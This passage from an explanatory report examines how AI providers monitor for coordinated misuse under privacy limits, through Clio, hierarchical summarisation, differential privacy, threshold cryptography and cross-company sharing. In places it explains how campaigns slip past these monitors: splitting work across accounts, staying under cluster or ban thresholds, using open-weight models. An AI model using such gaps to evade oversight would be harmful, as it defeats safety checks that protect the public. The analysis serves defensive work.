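Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, but according to Tamkin and colleagues, these runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised people can see the results.

Clio helped Anthropic find three kinds of coordinated abuse. In one case, an automated network of accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts because the wording varied, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

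A suspicious cluster starts an investigation in which designated staff read the conversations. Anthropic does not ban anyone on the basis of a cluster alone. Clio works on batches of past conversations, unlike the live clustering monitor tested by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, which can refuse a request on the spot.

Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitors. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged each cluster of conversations with another model's ratings of how concerning those conversations were. The classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A provider could use such comparisons to find groups of honest specialists whom its monitor repeatedly interrupts.

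### Summarising one user at a time

Clio analyzes activity across many users, so Anthropic uses a second system to examine individuals more closely. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* describes this system, which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues developed for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. A model first condenses each exchange, which can be very long, into a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that best support its conclusion, so a reviewer can check them.

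Summarizing many requests together is useful when the harm is visible only in aggregate. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A summary of hundreds of such requests can show which it is, but a classifier that reduces each exchange to a score probably can't.

Human raters found 96% of the summaries of individual exchanges accurate enough to judge harm. The user-level reports are harder to check. Summaries give reviewers less to read, but they may still contain private information, so Anthropic restricts access to them in the same way as to the original conversations. The method also usually accumulates evidence separately for each user, so someone who divides a task among twenty accounts would appear in twenty separate reports.

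### Minimum sizes and small campaigns

A minimum cluster size protects privacy by removing rare activity, but a misuse monitor often needs to find rare activity. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts. Clio would discard the Bangladeshi news operation, which used 29 accounts, if it formed its own cluster. Lowering the minimum to 20 would keep that cluster, but might also expose a support group of 20 people with the same illness.

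This conflict is likely to grow. The specialists at Imperial College linked one research cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies. Higher minimums make sense for published research, but they would make the same output even less useful for finding small campaigns.

Sampling also hides small campaigns. The Bangladeshi operation requested about 100 packages of articles. If each package took one conversation, a 1% sample of all traffic would include about one of those conversations, too few to reveal a pattern.

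Switching off the minimums, as Anthropic does, solves only part of the problem. A campaign of matched benign requests would probably join a large cluster of honest users who want the same help. That cluster would exceed any minimum, but its summary would describe the honest users. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for identifying rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it might miss harm spread subtly over several requests.

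### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy instead limits, by proof, how much any one person's data can affect what a system releases. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. In its simplest form, a method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs E,

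Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, so anyone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether that record was in the data. A more general version adds a small allowance, δ, to the upper limit on the probability.

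The definition also covers groups. Removing 20 records is the same as removing one record 20 times, and each removal can change the probability by a factor of e^ε. For k records, the limit is therefore

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E]

If each record contains everything from one account, then under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, a group of 20 coordinated accounts can change a result's probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

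That factor also limits detection. If an alarm goes off 1% of the time when there is no campaign, it can go off at most 7.4% of the time when there is a campaign of 20 accounts. A better model reading the same private output can't raise this limit.

Suppose 100 accounts normally ask about a subject. A common way to keep the count private is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. The noise has a typical size of 1/ε, or ten accounts at ε = 0.1. To keep false alarms at 1%, the monitor has to ignore any count below about 139. A campaign that adds 20 accounts brings the true count to 120, so the alarm goes off only if the noise adds another 19. The table shows how often the monitor would catch campaigns of different sizes.

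| Accounts in the campaign | Caught at ε = 0.1 | Caught at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 83% |
| 20 | 7.4% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 83% | nearly 100% |

At ε = 1, the count still protects a single account reasonably well but reveals a campaign of 20 accounts. So a provider can protect individual accounts and still detect a campaign if it can accept weaker privacy and the campaign is large enough. But the table assumes that exactly 100 honest accounts ask about the subject each time. Real numbers vary, which makes every campaign harder to detect.

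Repeating the count doesn't avoid the limit, because the ε of each release adds to the total. A provider that published a weekly count at ε = 0.1 would reach a total ε of 5.2 in a year. To keep the year's total at 0.1, it would need to add 52 times as much noise to each count. A slow campaign normally becomes easier to detect as evidence builds up, but here each new count weakens every user's privacy.

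### Differential privacy in use

Urania, a system from Google, applies this guarantee to the kind of analysis Clio does. It finds the cluster centres with a private algorithm, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then selects common keywords from the remaining clusters, again with noise. The model that writes the summaries receives only these keywords, so it can't leak a detail from a conversation even if it fails to follow its instructions.

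Stronger privacy gives a less detailed picture. On a public set of chats, Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified, non-private version of Clio. As they tightened the privacy settings, the share of topics that Urania recovered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of about 5, a much weaker privacy guarantee than the 0.1 in the example. The researchers couldn't tell which topics disappeared, but they suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation.

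Google has since used Urania with much stronger protection. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. It grouped the conversations into roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, and excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The conversations were a random sample from a very large service, which strengthens the guarantee because any particular conversation was probably not included.

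In both studies, the privacy guarantee covers each conversation rather than each person. At ε = 0.04, someone with 50 conversations in Google's sample could change a result's probability by a factor of up to 7.4, so heavy users get less protection than the small ε suggests. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users to future work.

Another Google system already protects whole users, though for simpler statistics. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. Phones encrypt transcripts from users who have agreed to share them, and only approved software running in protected hardware can decrypt them. A model inside that hardware sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives only the noisy totals, with ε = 1 for each user. Outsiders can inspect the software. Lagzdin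 and Ramage say that even a question written to single out one person would not reveal that person's answer. This suits product research well, but it also means a safety team couldn't use the system to find the person behind a threat.

### From a pattern to an account

A provider can't ban an account on the basis of a differentially private result, because the result would have been almost the same without that account. To ban accounts, the provider needs a separate step in which authorised staff check identifiable records. They could use the private statistics to choose which subject and period to examine, so that they don't have to search everything.

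This second step has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, so privacy depends on who can open the records, what justification they need, how much they can see, and whether someone checks afterwards. The step also exposes innocent people. If a campaign raises a count from 100 accounts to 120, five out of six accounts that reviewers open will be innocent.

| System, all in use | Adds up evidence over | Main protection | Can lead to an account |
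|---|---|---|---|
| Clio for research | Many accounts | Minimum sizes and model checks | No |
| Clio for safety | Many accounts | Restricted access | Yes |
| Hierarchical summarisation | Usually one user | Restricted access | Yes |
| Urania | Many conversations | Differential privacy | No |
| Google's Recorder system | Many users | Protected hardware and differential privacy | No |

Every system in the table that can lead to an account relies on restricted access rather than anonymity.

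### Records that unlock at a threshold

Cryptography can enforce part of this second step by keeping records unreadable until enough evidence has built up. The basic tool is secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. With a threshold of two, the key could be the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each piece could be another point on the line. Finding the key takes two pieces, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

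Apple announced the best-known design of this kind in August 2021, to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users uploaded to iCloud. The user's phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints from child-safety organisations. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted voucher, without revealing on the phone whether the photo matched. Each matching voucher would give Apple one piece of a key for that account. Apple planned a threshold of 30 matches, at which it could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos. A person would check these copies before Apple reported the user. Phones would also send occasional fake matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold.

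Apple estimated that the chance of the system wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. This was a strong safeguard against ordinary errors, but most critics worried about deliberate changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that a government could order Apple to add political images to the list, and users could not tell because the list was encrypted. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands and would use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, two Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, also warned that governments could repurpose such a system.

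Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's operating system and produced unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple said that a second, secret fingerprint check on its servers would catch these. It paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning private data could lead to demands for broader surveillance and give data thieves new ways to attack.

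Apple's threshold counted known images with no time limit, so spreading photos out over years would not have avoided it. But it counted each account separately, so someone with 20 accounts could have stored 29 known images in each, 580 in total, without unlocking any of them.

This design would be harder for an AI provider to use because there is no list of forbidden requests to match against. A classifier could instead release a piece of the decryption key each time it flags a request, but its mistakes would be more common and more correlated. A nurse who often asks about overdoses might trigger enough flags to unlock her records, while a well-divided campaign would trigger none and stay encrypted. The provider's model also has to read each request to answer it, so the encryption would mainly protect stored conversations from the provider's own staff.

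### Matching lists between companies

When a campaign uses several providers, each might hold a different piece of it. Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Suppose two AI companies want to know whether accounts they have banned used the same payment cards. One common method works like this:

1. Both companies convert each card number x into a number H(x) with the same hash function.
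2. The first company raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the second raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results.
3. Each company raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and shares the results where necessary.
4. A card on both lists produces the same final number, H(x)^(ab), whichever company started. Cards on only one list don't match anything.

The arithmetic uses a number system where nobody knows a practical way to undo the powers. Exchanging hashes instead would be unsafe because someone could hash every possible card or phone number and look for matches. Google uses a version of the method to warn people about leaked passwords, and Apple's plan used one to compare fingerprints.

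Private set intersection lets companies find the cards they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists, but it can't make weak evidence stronger. A campaign that uses a different card at each company produces no match, and the companies couldn't match people by their personhood credentials either. When there is a match, it can still be innocent. A dishonest company could also add cards to its list to find out whether a competitor has those customers.

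The companies also have to decide which customers to put on the lists. Comparing all customers would reveal which honest people use both services. Comparing only banned accounts would protect most of them but miss any campaign that stays below every company's threshold for a ban.

### What banks share

Banks have had to make the same choice, and most of their information-sharing schemes require some suspicion first. In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from lawsuits when they share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing. Participation is voluntary, and participants must register with FinCEN. One of the banks that sold Ratzlaf a cashier's cheque could have used such a rule to ask the other banks about him only if that one cheque had seemed suspicious.

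Singapore's COSMIC, which began in April 2024, is more structured. The country's financial regulator runs the platform, and six large banks use it to share information about companies that may be involved in laundering through shell companies, abuse of trade finance, or the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank can share a customer's details only when the customer shows enough warning signs. Most customers' details therefore stay with their own bank, but a customer that shows a few signs at each of several banks may not show enough at any one of them to allow sharing.

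Transaction Monitoring Netherlands came closest to combining weak evidence from several companies. Five Dutch banks set it up in 2020 to analyse their business customers' payments together, with the customers' identities replaced by codes. The banks didn't need to suspect a customer first, so the project could look for patterns no single bank would notice. The Dutch data-protection authority warned that plans to extend joint monitoring would amount to mass surveillance. In 2024 the banks decided to wind the project down because new EU rules would not allow such broad monitoring.

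Those rules, which take effect in July 2027, let banks and authorities form partnerships to share information, mainly about customers who are or might be higher risk. A bank must assess the information itself before using it to make a decision about a customer, which is a sensible protection against one bank's mistake spreading to the others.

### What AI companies share

AI companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In testimony published as *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director says it has established a system for sharing information about threats involving the most advanced AI. The director doesn't suggest that members pool customers' conversations.

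FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes an April 2026 plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models through distillation. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), they share it through the Forum to detect and block these attempts. The companies have a strong reason to cooperate because distillation threatens their own business. They may be slower to share information about fraud and other misuse that harms outsiders, although OpenAI did tip off Anthropic about the operation in Kenya.

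Competition law also makes AI companies cautious. Competitors that exchange customer information or agree to refuse the same people could face accusations of collusion. The Slop's *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, a secondary report that relies on unnamed sources, says the companies are unsure how much they may share under existing antitrust guidance. US authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law if companies did it properly. A description of an attack tool fits that guidance more clearly than a joint list of banned customers does. Errors in such a list would also do more damage, because a person banned by mistake could lose access to every major model at once.

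In August 2026, a group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia proposed another system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, for sharing information about threats involving AI agents. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports it as a plan, and the table separates it from existing schemes.

| Scheme | What qualifies for sharing | Status |
|---|---|---|
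| US section 314(b) | Suspected laundering or terrorist financing | In use |
| Singapore's COSMIC | A customer with enough warning signs | In use since 2024 |
| Transaction Monitoring Netherlands | Business payments, without prior suspicion | Banks chose to end it in 2024 |
| EU partnerships | Mainly higher-risk customers | Rules apply from July 2027 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Threats to or from advanced AI, including distillation | In use, detailed rules not public |
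| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Threats involving AI agents | Proposed |

None of the AI schemes has publicly described anything like the Dutch project, which could find a pattern before any one company was suspicious.

### Records that nobody can pool

A warning from another company helps only if the provider receiving it still has records to search. With a 30-day limit like Anthropic's, a provider that hears about a campaign six weeks after it ended will usually have deleted the conversations. Keeping them for five years, as banks do with the records supporting their suspicious activity reports, would help investigators but also expose far more private text to theft, legal demands and misuse by staff.

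A provider could keep less revealing records for longer. It could store an account's cumulative sum and a scrambled version of the payment details, which would help it recognise a returning customer. These records would be much less useful for explaining a divided task, because someone has to read the requests to see how the pieces fit together.

Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. Hospitals, law firms and banks have good reasons to want this. Live classifiers can still check each request, but investigators can't reread the conversations later. Tamkin and colleagues say that even Clio's safety runs leave out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. An employee of a trusted organisation, or someone who steals its key, could still misuse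 the account. Anthropic's rules require it to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, so zero retention is presumably unavailable for those models.

Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because someone who runs one on their own computer creates no records at any provider. In the decomposition experiments, an open model divided the task and combined the answers, so even a complete pool of every company's logs would have contained only the questions sent to the strong model. As open models improve, attackers may need to send fewer questions to strong models.
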